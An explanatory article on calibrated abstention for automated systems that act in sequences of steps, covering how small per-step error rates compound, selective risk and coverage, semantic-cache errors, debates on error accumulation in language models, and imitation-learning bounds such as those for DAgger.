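# Calibrated abstention in sequential decisions: how small error rates compound and how to keep them low

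## An imitator that must know when to act

Calibrated abstention is a method for running an automated system that can do only part of a job. At each step, the system either acts or abstains, leaving the step to a fallback such as a person. It chooses based on an estimate of how likely the action is to be right. The estimates are calibrated if they match the results over many steps, so that nine in ten actions rated 90% likely to be right turn out right.

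*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) traces the idea of classifiers that may decline to answer back some sixty years. The paper deals with single decisions, in which the classifier either labels a picture or answers "don't know". The problem is harder when decisions come in sequence, because each action changes the situation in which the system must choose the next one.

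Suppose a mail-order company wants software to take over its refund desk. An ordinary refund takes staff about twenty small steps. They find the order, compare the delivery date with the thirty-day return window, read the complaint, perhaps ask for a photograph, decide whether the item is faulty or merely unwanted, work out the amount, pay it, write to the customer and close the case. The company trains the software on records of thousands of cases to choose, at each step, what a clerk would choose. The software will handle some steps well and others badly, and it has not been told which.

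### People in small workspaces

Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research non-profit Ought posed the problem in this form in a talk called "Factored Cognition" in the spring of 2018. Ought wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces so small that nobody needs to see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a short introduction to the project, starts with a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question but may hand up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of herself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and, in the next round, a hundred assistants of its own.

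In the practical version, each person works in a workspace, a page that holds one question, some notes and any answers received so far. They can add a note, reply, or ask a sub-question, which goes to somebody else in a fresh workspace. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a worker who has to find 351 × 5019. The worker asks other people for 300 × 5019, then for 50 × 5019, then for the sum of those two results and 5019, and replies 1,761,669.

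Workers share only what is in the workspaces. This matters for the later software because each step then leaves a clean record of the context, meaning everything the person could see when she had to choose, and the action she took. A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The talk treats the human worker, called the expert, as a policy with no memory from one step to the next. The imitator is a system trained to choose the action the expert would choose. *Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) similarly describes an AI whose central loop is to match a reference human's behaviour as closely as possible.

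Real records can omit the reason for an action. If a clerk refused a refund because of a phone call that nobody wrote down, the record pairs her refusal with a context that does not explain it.

### From copying to imitating

The talk describes a handover to software in stages. In the first stage, the software keeps a table of contexts and the actions people took in them. When a context recurs exactly, the software repeats the recorded action. Otherwise, a person does the step. Programmers call this memoization, or caching.

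This approach can still be useful because small workspaces make repeats common, and Ought's taxonomy adds a technique that makes them more common. Workers can pass around pointers, numbered placeholders for data that they open only if they need to. To find the length of a list, a worker asks whether the list is empty and, if it is not, asks for the length of the remainder and adds one. She never looks at the entries, so her recorded actions work for lists with any contents. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports that Derek Elkins, an engineer there, worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and that the recorded actions were enough to evaluate every later expression without a person.

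The lambda calculus has only a few rules, unlike most work. Ought's *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, an essay on software for conversations, notes that a system that replies only when it has seen the same transcript before will nearly always stay silent. Exact matching also rarely finds an answer in more recent tests on language models. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), a test of memory for language-model agents, a store of verified answers for exact repeats could answer just 13% of queries in one step. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 shopping requests, no two alike, to an exact-match cache, and it never supplied an answer.

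Abstention becomes a problem at the second stage, where the software imitates people in contexts that only resemble recorded ones. With an exact-match table, the software acts only when the context is in the table. A trained model produces an output for every context, including those it has learned nothing about, so something else has to decide whether to use the output. Ought's essay on dialogs describes this problem in existing systems, which could propose a reply but could not estimate how likely it was to be appropriate. The essay mostly sets that problem aside, but its proposed design makes whether to act a choice at every step. A special action, WAIT, pauses the software until a person or another program changes the workspace. The essay doesn't settle how the software would know when to choose WAIT. The talk also leaves the step to people wherever the imitator cannot handle it.

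Chakraborty and colleagues also tested GPTCache, which lacks a good rule for holding back. It returns a stored answer when a new request is close enough to an old one. It answered about 91% of the identically phrased shopping requests, and every one of those answers was wrong. Closeness doesn't make a stored answer appropriate. If an order for a USB-C cable follows a similarly worded order for AAA batteries, the second customer gets batteries. Every stored answer was bound to be wrong in this test because no two requests had the same right answer, so the error rate should be lower in ordinary use.

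Their own system, GenCache, stores a small program that builds a fresh answer. If a new request doesn't fit the program's pattern, GenCache passes it to the language model. GenCache answered 98% of the identically phrased requests, about 2% of them wrongly. When the phrasing varied, it answered 84%, about 8% of them wrongly. Given "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", one stored program searched for a product named "it in black".

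A stricter similarity cutoff helps, but it doesn't reliably keep wrong answers within a set limit. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, so no single cutoff separates them. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) ran GPTCache on five query streams, with limits on wrong answers of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The cache exceeded the limit in six of the fifteen combinations with a cutoff of 0.97, at worst by a factor of about ten, and in five with a cutoff of 0.99.

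### Usually right, and still a poor guide

An imitator can have high average accuracy and still be unsafe, partly because routine steps dominate the average. Most steps in a refund case are opening records and comparing dates, which any competent imitator gets right. Only one or two steps move money, so errors there barely lower the average, even though they account for most of the possible harm.

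An imitator that matched the staff perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. *Many Steps into One* includes a cache modelled on vCache, which limits how often reused answers disagree with the language model behind the cache. Checked against the true answers, 62–92% of the reused answers were wrong, roughly the model's own failure rate on those tasks. So a guarantee of faithful imitation can hold even when most of the answers are wrong. Recorded actions can also become outdated. If the company shortens its return window to fourteen days and the new rule does not appear in the context, even an exact match now yields the wrong action.

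An imitator can also go wrong when it cannot do everything the expert can. Suppose that clerks with a disputed delivery usually phone the courier and sometimes, on a busy day, refuse the refund. The software cannot make calls, but it can send refusals. Refusal is the available action that most often matches what the clerks did, so an imitator scored on matches will refuse every time. The company would want the software to email the courier and wait a few days, but no clerk ever did that, so it would earn no credit for matching. Failing that, the company would want the software to abstain.

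### What the talk claims, and how to count it

Stuhlmüller's claim takes up two sentences of the talk. Algorithms that make several choices in sequence must be well calibrated about when their actions are appropriate, and above all they must produce very few false positives. Otherwise even a fairly low probability of a false positive could cascade into a series of inappropriate actions. He gave no figures and no proof, and Ought had no such system to measure: Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) lists even cache-based automation as something still to build. (A separate project, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, took on the calibration part, and the talk has its own doubts about what automating 90% of actions would achieve.)

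A false positive here is a step where the system takes an inappropriate action, one the expert would neither take nor endorse on reflection. Each step has four possible outcomes.

| | The system acts | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Its action would be appropriate | Correct action: it pays a refund that a clerk would have paid | False abstention: it leaves a plain, valid refund to a clerk |
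| Its action would be inappropriate | False positive: it pays for an item outside the return window | Correct abstention: it leaves the doubtful case to a clerk |

The two errors have different consequences. *MemBoost* (2026) notes that in a cache, a false hit harms correctness, while a false miss only loses savings.

In medical and security alarms, "positive" means "something is wrong", so a false positive is a needless alarm and the remedy is to interrupt people less. Here it means "I may act", so reducing false positives generally means interrupting people more. Terms can vary even within a single paper. Chakraborty and colleagues call a wrong reuse a "negative hit" in their results table and a false positive in the text.

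Error rates are also confusing, because the same errors look large or small depending on the denominator. In an invented example of 1,000 steps at the refund desk, the imitator's proposed action is appropriate at 900 steps and inappropriate at 100. It acts on 780 of the appropriate proposals and 20 of the inappropriate ones, and abstains on the other 200.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
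| Coverage: share of steps on which the system acts | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Selective risk: share of its actions that are wrong | 20 / 800 | 2.5% |
| False-positive rate: share of the inappropriate proposals on which it acts anyway | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Per-step error rate: share of all steps with a wrong action | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |

All the error measures in the table describe the same twenty mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv report selective risk. *MVR-cache* (2026) divides false positives by all new prompts, so its "error rate" is a per-step error rate.

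In Geifman and El-Yaniv's notation the system is a pair (f, g). The function f proposes an answer for a context x, and g(x) is 1 if the system uses the answer and 0 if it returns "don't know". Coverage is the expected value of g(x). Selective risk is the expected loss on the cases it accepts, divided by coverage:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Here y is the right answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying selective risk by coverage gives the per-step error rate (0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02).

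A designer can usually lower selective risk by accepting lower coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network that labels small photographs with about 93.5% accuracy and let it decline the doubtful ones. It answered 96% of the test pictures when they aimed for at most 5% error, and 79% when they aimed for 1%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes fixing the risk and maximising coverage from fixing the coverage and minimising risk. The first is the natural choice for a chain of decisions in which the main danger is a wrong action.

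These terms let us separate the claim into three parts. Calibration concerns only the stated probabilities. An imitator that put 90% on each of the thousand refund steps would be perfectly calibrated, since 900 of its proposals are appropriate, but its probabilities would not help find the other hundred. Because every step has the same probability, the imitator could only use it to act on all of them or none.

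A system can have a low false-positive rate without being calibrated, because the rate depends on the decisions it makes. A system that never acts, for example, has no false positives. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that their method needs only a score that ranks the cases in the right order, and the score need not be a true probability. Calibration becomes useful when someone has to decide where in that ranking to stop.

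The cascade combines two effects. The first is that errors accumulate. Ought's taxonomy notes that the more calls there are, the more likely it is that at least one fails, and it makes this point about human workers, before any software is involved. The second is that a wrong action can make later steps wrong too. If the imitator marks an unwanted kettle as faulty at step six, it will then offer free return postage, refund the full price and log a complaint against the supplier, as a clerk would for a faulty kettle.

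Chakraborty and colleagues saw a mild form of this in an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services and makes about 16 model calls per incident. In 3 of 298 incidents, a reused answer sent the agent to the wrong troubleshooting document and the diagnosis failed. This did no damage because they had limited the agent to reversible steps. At the refund desk, by contrast, the company may not recover the money it pays out.

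## How small error rates add up over a chain

The refund software takes a wrong action on 2% of its steps, and each refund requires about twenty steps. If the errors are independent, about a third of refunds will contain at least one.

To get this figure, work out the chance that nothing goes wrong. If each step has probability p of a wrong action, it passes without one with probability 1 − p. For independent steps, where the outcome of one says nothing about the others, these probabilities multiply. A chain of n steps therefore stays clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and the whole-chain error rate is the remainder:

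$$P(\text{at least one wrong action}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For the refund desk, 0.98^20 is about 0.67, which leaves 33%.

The whole-chain error rate is at most np, even if the steps aren't independent. Suppose the company reviews a thousand refunds and marks the file once for every wrong action. On average it will make 1,000 × np marks. There can't be more marked files than marks, so on average at most 1,000 × np files will have an error. This is called Boole's inequality, or the union bound. If the steps have different error rates, the bound is their sum. For the refund desk the bound is 40%, somewhat above the 33% for independent steps.

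| Per-step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because, for small p, the chance of at least one wrong action is close to 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on the product np. When np is 1, chains contain one wrong action on average, but 37% contain none because others contain two or more. The bound np is tight in the lower left of the table but useless in the upper right, where it reaches 1,000%.

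A designer usually starts with an error budget, the largest whole-chain error rate the company will accept. Dividing the budget by the number of steps, n, gives a safe per-step rate. A budget of 1% over 100 steps allows about 0.01% per step, or one wrong action in 10,000. For a twenty-step refund, the same budget allows 0.05% per step, a fortieth of the software's present rate.

The half-life is the number of steps at which a chain has a 50% chance of containing an error. It is roughly ln 2 / p, or 0.69 / p, where p is the error rate per step. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, puts it at about 70 steps for a 1% error rate and 700 for 0.1%. The refund software's half-life is 34 steps.

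*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to make the optimistic point that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the chain a system can complete. If p is the error rate per step, a chain can run for about ln(s) / ln(1 − p) steps before its chance of success drops to s. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it doubles the half-life, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%, from 69 to 138. A 50% chance of success is a low standard, though. If the chain has to succeed 99% of the time, a system with 99% accuracy per step can take only one step.

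### What abstention does to p

With abstention, the per-step error rate p is the product of two rates: how often the system's action would be inappropriate, and how often it acts on those occasions anyway. If its action would be inappropriate on 10% of steps and its false-positive rate is 2%, p is 0.2%. Over a 500-step chain, the system will on average propose 50 inappropriate actions and hold back on 49 of them. With an average of one wrong action per chain, about 63% of chains will contain at least one.

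The system also holds back when it need not. If it abstains on 5% of the other 450 steps, that adds 22 or 23 false abstentions, for a total of about 72. So the company answers 72 requests for help per chain and still finds a wrong action in nearly two chains out of three. (This assumes that the people who answer never make mistakes.)

To bring the 500-step chain's error rate down to 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 inappropriate proposals. Unlike extra caution, a better imitator would reduce both errors and requests for help. If it proposed an inappropriate action on only 1% of steps, with the other rates unchanged, the whole-chain error rate would be 9.5% and the system would abstain about 30 times. It is doubtful that the false-positive rate would stay at 2%, since a better imitator's remaining mistakes may be the hardest to spot.

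### Trees of sub-questions

Ought studied work in which questions branch. If every question splits into two for ten levels, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 questions, although any path from top to bottom passes through only eleven. With a 0.1% error rate per question, a chain of eleven contains at least one error about 1.1% of the time, while the whole tree contains at least one 87% of the time. Keeping the chance of any error in the tree within 1% would require an error rate of about one in 200,000 per question.

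The number of people grows even faster in the thought experiment with a hundred assistants, reaching 10,101 after two rounds of delegation. If each person did one task and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 64%.

A tree has an advantage, though, because a wrong answer near the bottom may never affect the top. Suppose a worker who receives a wrong answer passes the error on with probability r, and otherwise notices it or turns out not to need that answer. An error k levels down reaches the top with probability r^k, and there are 2^k questions at that level. By the union bound, the chance that the top answer is wrong is at most

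$$p\,\left[1 + 2r + (2r)^2 + \dots + (2r)^{10}\right]$$

If r is 1, the bracket is 2,047, as before. If r is one half, every term is 1 and the bracket is 11, so a 0.1% error rate per question gives an error rate of at most 1.1% at the top of the tree. If r is below one half, the sum stays bounded no matter how deep the tree is. With a hundred helpers per worker instead of two, r would have to be below 1% for this to hold.

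The size of r depends on the task. A worker who multiplies 351 by 5019 by adding partial products passes on nearly every mistake she receives. But if she asks for ten reasons to doubt a claim and needs only one good one, she can lose several answers without harm.

### When chains or steps differ

So far, every step has had the same error rate, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of the chains are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 2% error rate per step. The average is still 1%, but over 100 steps only 43% of chains contain an error, compared with 63% if all chains were alike. This is because all the errors occur in the hard chains, many of which contain several. Among chains with no errors after 100 steps, only 12% are hard, so the error rate at the next step is about 0.23%. However long the chains get, at most half of them can contain an error.

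Uneven error rates across the steps of a chain don't lower the chance that the chain contains an error. Suppose every refund has two steps with a 20% error rate each and eighteen steps with no errors. The average error rate per step is again 2%, but 36% of refunds contain an error, slightly more than the 33% when every step has the same error rate.

The benefit of unequal chains also nearly disappears when errors are rare. With an average error rate of 0.01% per step over 100 steps, splitting the chains into easy and hard halves lowers the whole-chain error rate from 0.995% to 0.990%. Very few chains have two errors at this rate, so clustering makes little difference. A designer with a strict error limit may as well use np to estimate the whole-chain error rate.

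At higher rates, the dependence between steps matters a great deal. An error rate of 1% at each of 100 steps can produce any whole-chain error rate from 1% to 100%. The whole-chain rate is 1% if one chain in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, 63% if errors at different steps are independent, and 100% if every chain contains exactly one error.

An exact formula that needs no independence uses h_i, the error rate at step i among chains that have had no error so far:

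$$P(\text{at least one wrong action}) = 1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

Each factor in this product assumes that no earlier action was wrong. So if a wrong action makes later ones more likely, it adds to the damage but doesn't change the probability that the chain contains at least one wrong action.

### LeCun's argument about language models

The best-known use of the compounding formula is an argument against language models, which write an answer as a chain of tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each based on those before it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the argument on a slide for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). The slide shows a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer out of the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with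 probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He prefers a design that plans an answer by searching for a good one before putting it into words.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Asked whether true statements in the training data might pull a model back towards the truth, he said no. He argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still considered autoregressive models doomed in September 2025, and Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience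 in April 2026 that language models are not the future of AI.

The slide gives no value for e, but the strength of the argument depends on it. If e were 1% per token, a 5,000-token answer would almost never be correct. For an answer of that length to have even odds of being correct, e would have to be about 0.014%, or one error in 7,200 tokens. So when a model writes a long correct answer, either e is very small or one of the formula's assumptions is wrong. Miranda lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

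Independence is the least important assumption, because if every h_i is at least ε, the product formula above still limits the chance of a clean chain to at most (1 − ε)^n. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that the chance of an acceptable answer falls at least exponentially with length under two main conditions. While the answer is still acceptable, the chance that the next token ruins it must stay above some fixed floor, and later tokens must never undo the damage. The remaining questions are whether such a floor exists and whether errors are permanent.

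### Whether the errors sit at a few tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea of a uniform error rate. They divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. Each group has its own error rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

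If the error rate on non-key tokens is close to zero, an answer's reliability depends on k, the number of key tokens. If k grows like the square root of n, the answer's length in tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens might contain only 100 key ones, and a 1% error rate on those would leave it correct 37% of the time. If k stops growing at some length, the chance of a correct answer stops falling too.

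This improvement comes entirely from the assumption that k grows more slowly than n. Concentrating the errors within a chain slightly lowers the chance that the whole chain is correct, as it did with the two dangerous refund steps. If the average error rate is 1% per token and all the errors fall on 9% of the tokens, each of those key tokens has an 11% error rate. A 100-token answer is then correct 35% of the time, compared with 37% if the errors are spread evenly.

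The evidence for that assumption is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. If that share is the same in long and short texts, k grows in proportion to n and the decay stays exponential. They suppose instead that even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions, which is plausible for some tasks. Also, a model could still get the tokens that depend on distant context right, so the measurement doesn't show where errors occur. As they acknowledge, nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

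More direct research on where answers go wrong finds that a few tokens matter far more than the rest. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that models are highly uncertain at only a minority of tokens, many of which are points where the reasoning can go in different directions.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had a small model answer maths problems and compared its predictions, token by token, with those of a stronger model. The two disagreed sharply at about 8% of tokens. When the stronger model chose only those tokens, the small model recovered most of the stronger model's ability. This is a form of abstention with the stronger model as fallback, though finding those tokens requires the stronger model's predictions at the other tokens too. The sharpest disagreements cluster about 5% of the way into an answer and fall to an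 ordinary level by about 20%. If errors follow the same pattern, the error rate falls after the opening, but they may not, since two models can prefer different tokens that are both fine.

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring errors. They collected 1,610 answers to maths problems from seven small models. From successive tokens in each answer, they had the model finish the answer 64 times and measured the share of correct results. They define a cliff token as one where this share drops sharply, in practice by at least 18 percentage points. One model, factorising 1,092, wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there ended in a wrong answer.

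They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the answers. To check that these tokens caused the errors, they restarted wrong answers just before or just after the first cliff. For one model on school-level problems, restarting before the cliff gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% after it. A model may also be confident at a cliff. Qwen3-8B, one of the two largest models tested, gave the harmful token a probability above 99% at nearly half of its cliffs, so a rule that abstains on low token probabilities would not have abstained there.

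Rare errors are consistent with LeCun's formula if the per-token error rate, e, is small. When e is 0.1%, a 500-token answer contains 0.5 errors on average. Measuring how accuracy changes with answer length is a better test of the formula.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran that test with about 200,000 prompts, three models and eight mechanical tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers. A constant, independent error rate fitted the results poorly. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on short tasks, then dropped as tasks got longer. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small inaccuracies that build up inside the model without visible effect until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token.

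Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions, the formula gives an accuracy of 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)) for a task of length c, where e here is the base of natural logarithms. The table uses r = 0.0001 for illustration and also shows results for a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

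| Task length | Accuracy with a constant error rate | Accuracy with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

The threshold curve predicts higher accuracy than the compounding formula on short tasks and lower accuracy just beyond the drop. A tester who measured 98% accuracy at length 50 would expect 96% at length 100 from the compounding formula, but would get 63%. The threshold formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula did fit once the prompt forced the model to add digit by digit, which suggests that the model had been switching methods as the numbers grew. It is unknown whether the curve holds for less mechanical work.

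The error rate can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, so assuming a constant rate can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

### Harmless and repaired errors

Many departures from an expected answer do no harm. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that text can differ from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true. Majumdar defines errors accordingly. A synonym or paraphrase doesn't count as an error, and an answer fails only when it has drifted too far from the intended meaning. Under this definition, the error rate e may be much smaller than the rate at which a model picks an unexpected word.

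Models sometimes repair real errors. About a third of the 358 answers with a cliff token still ended up correct. In one of them, the chance of success had fallen to 16%, but the model then wrote "But wait" and rechecked its arithmetic, which raised the chance to 80%. The proportion somewhat overstates repair, because a cliff token only lowers the chance of success, and some answers would have been correct without any repair. Even so, the proportion is hard to reconcile with the view that errors are always permanent. Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that errors can be repaired from outside, by sampling several answers and taking the majority.

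How much a checker can repair depends on the task. Majumdar contrasts code, where a checker can often catch a mismatched bracket or a wrong data type early and correct it before the error spreads, with poetry, where it can't assess a poem's overall shape from the first few lines. The formal results support this contrast only loosely. They give an upper bound on how fast errors build up in code-like tasks and a lower bound for poem-like ones, but they don't specify the constants needed to show a gap between the two.

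Miranda proposes a model in which an answer moves between two states, on track and off track, with some chance of recovery at every step. The post presents this as a hypothesis to test and reports no data. Suppose, for example, that an answer on track has a 1% chance of going off at each step, and an answer off track has a 10% chance of returning. In the long run, as many answers return as go off at each step, so the share on track settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, whereas without recovery it would fall towards zero.

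That 91% is the chance of being on track at a given moment. The chance of having gone off track at least once in 100 steps is still 63%, as in the original formula. Only the final state counts for a maths answer, so recovery provides most of the benefit LeCun's critics hope for. At the refund desk, the software may detect at step nineteen that it misread the delivery date at step three, but it may already have paid the refund.

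## How one wrong action makes the next more likely

Suppose the refund software makes a mistake at step three, with seventeen steps left, by requesting a photograph that is already in the file. The customer sends the photograph again with an angry note. Clerks check the file before they ask, so the training records contain no case with two requests and no example of what to do next. The software has to guess, and a bad guess makes the case even less like those in the records.

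Distribution shift is a difference between the contexts a system meets in use and those in its training data. Outside events often cause it, as when the company starts selling furniture, but here the system's own actions do. Behaviour cloning trains an imitator by ordinary supervised learning on recorded expert actions, so the imitator learns only from contexts that experts reached.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw the effect in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer by imitating a person's laps on a track floating in space. Adding more laps did not stop the kart from falling off, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a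 distance. Its imitator often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no examples of getting over one from so close.

An imitator's confidence is also least reliable in these contexts. The company can check calibration on cases held back from training, but clerks handled those cases too, so good results there don't show whether the imitator is calibrated on the case with two photograph requests.

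### The quadratic bound

This feedback leaves the whole-chain error rate unchanged but increases the damage after the first mistake. Let ε be the imitator's error rate per step in contexts the expert would reach, and let H be the horizon, the number of steps in the chain. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers, so every step from the first mistake onwards is wrong.

The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs H − t + 1 steps. The expected number of lost steps is therefore

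$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the expected loss is about 5 steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps raises the first figure to about 19 and the second to 0.2. The refund software, with a 2% error rate over 20 steps, would lose an average of 3.7 steps per refund instead of 0.4. A third of refunds would still contain an error, but each of those would lose about 11 of its 20 steps on average.

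Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Their general bound is εH², twice the figure above, because ε is an average over the chain and the errors can fall on any step. If they all fall on the first of 100 steps, an average error rate of 0.1% means a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps, or 10 lost steps on average.

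Mistakes can grow quadratically even when the damage isn't permanent. Suppose the software copies a yes-or-no answer from each step to the next and flips it by mistake 0.1% of the time. A second flip restores the right answer, but it usually comes too late to help, so on average 4.7 of the next 100 answers will still be wrong. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction with the same expected number of mistakes.

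### How much one mistake costs

The bound's worst case is too pessimistic for most steps at the refund desk. A clerk who takes over after the second photograph request can apologise and carry on, so the mistake adds a step or two. But if the software has already paid the wrong person, the clerk may be unable to get the money back. Recoverability captures this difference by measuring how much one wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert handles everything after it.

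Let u be the largest such cost in any context the imitator reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the imitator's extra loss is at most uHε′, where ε′ is its error rate in the contexts it reaches itself. In the proof, the expert first handles the whole chain. The imitator then takes over the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each change affects the outcome only if the imitator would act differently from the expert at the added step, in which case it adds at most u to the loss. After H changes the imitator handles the whole chain, and the total extra loss is at most uHε′.

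If each mistake loses at most 3 steps and ε′ is 0.1%, the expected loss over 100 steps is at most 0.3 steps. If one mistake can lose up to H steps, the bound is again quadratic in H.

Recoverability also determines how much late abstention helps. Suppose the software takes five steps to detect that a case has gone wrong, then hands it to a clerk, who needs the equivalent of three more steps to repair it. With a 0.1% error rate per step over 100 steps, the expected loss is at most about 0.8 steps, compared with 5 if nobody intervenes. But this works only if the software's confidence falls when the case goes wrong, and behaviour cloning does nothing to ensure that.

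### Asking the expert about the imitator's own contexts

Behaviour cloning reduces the error rate in the expert's contexts, whereas the linear bound needs a low error rate in the imitator's. Ross and colleagues designed a training method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to close this gap. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and an imitator learns from the records.
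2. The imitator performs the task, and the expert states what she would have done in each context it reached.
3. A new imitator learns from all the records collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

At the end, the designer keeps the imitator that does best in validation. In the kart game, after 15 rounds with one lap of training data each, DAgger's controller never fell off the track. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and DAgger's controller travelled about 3,000 on average. It did slightly better when the expert took some steps in early rounds. The expert freed Mario from obstacles, so the data covered more of the stage.

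DAgger helped less in a handwriting test, where the system read words one letter at a time and used its previous prediction to help identify the next letter. With behaviour cloning, it read 83.6% of letters correctly, compared with 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong letter changed only a small part of the next input, so mistakes had less effect on later predictions and DAgger had less to correct.

DAgger's guarantee has the form uHε plus a constant, where ε is now the lowest error rate any single policy available to the learner could achieve over all the collected contexts. If the model is too simple to handle both ordinary and damaged cases, more rounds won't fix that. The method also requires the imitator to make mistakes so that the expert can respond to them. A refund company would want to do this on a test copy of its system, where mistakes do no harm.

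### When behaviour cloning avoids the extra cost

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain behaviour cloning can often do as well when trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. For each recorded action, the learner's penalty is log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to that action.

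Their simplest result needs several conditions. The expert always takes the same action in the same context, and the policies available to the learner include the expert's. The total reward for a chain lies between 0 and R. The learner chooses from a finite set of policies, Π, of size |Π|. (For a neural network, a measure of the network's complexity replaces this number.) After n complete demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

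$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in the formula, although it can affect R and |Π|. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step, |Π| need not grow with the horizon, but if each step has separate parameters, log |Π| grows in proportion to the horizon. The table gives the resulting rates without constants. In the right-hand column, |Π_h| is the number of policies available for a single step.

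| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R, whatever the horizon | R log \|Π\| / n | HR log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step, so R = H | H log \|Π\| / n | H² log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |

The proof treats each demonstration as a single example. The imitator and the expert see the same contexts until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a chain is the same whichever of them is acting. The company can therefore estimate that chance from the expert's records.

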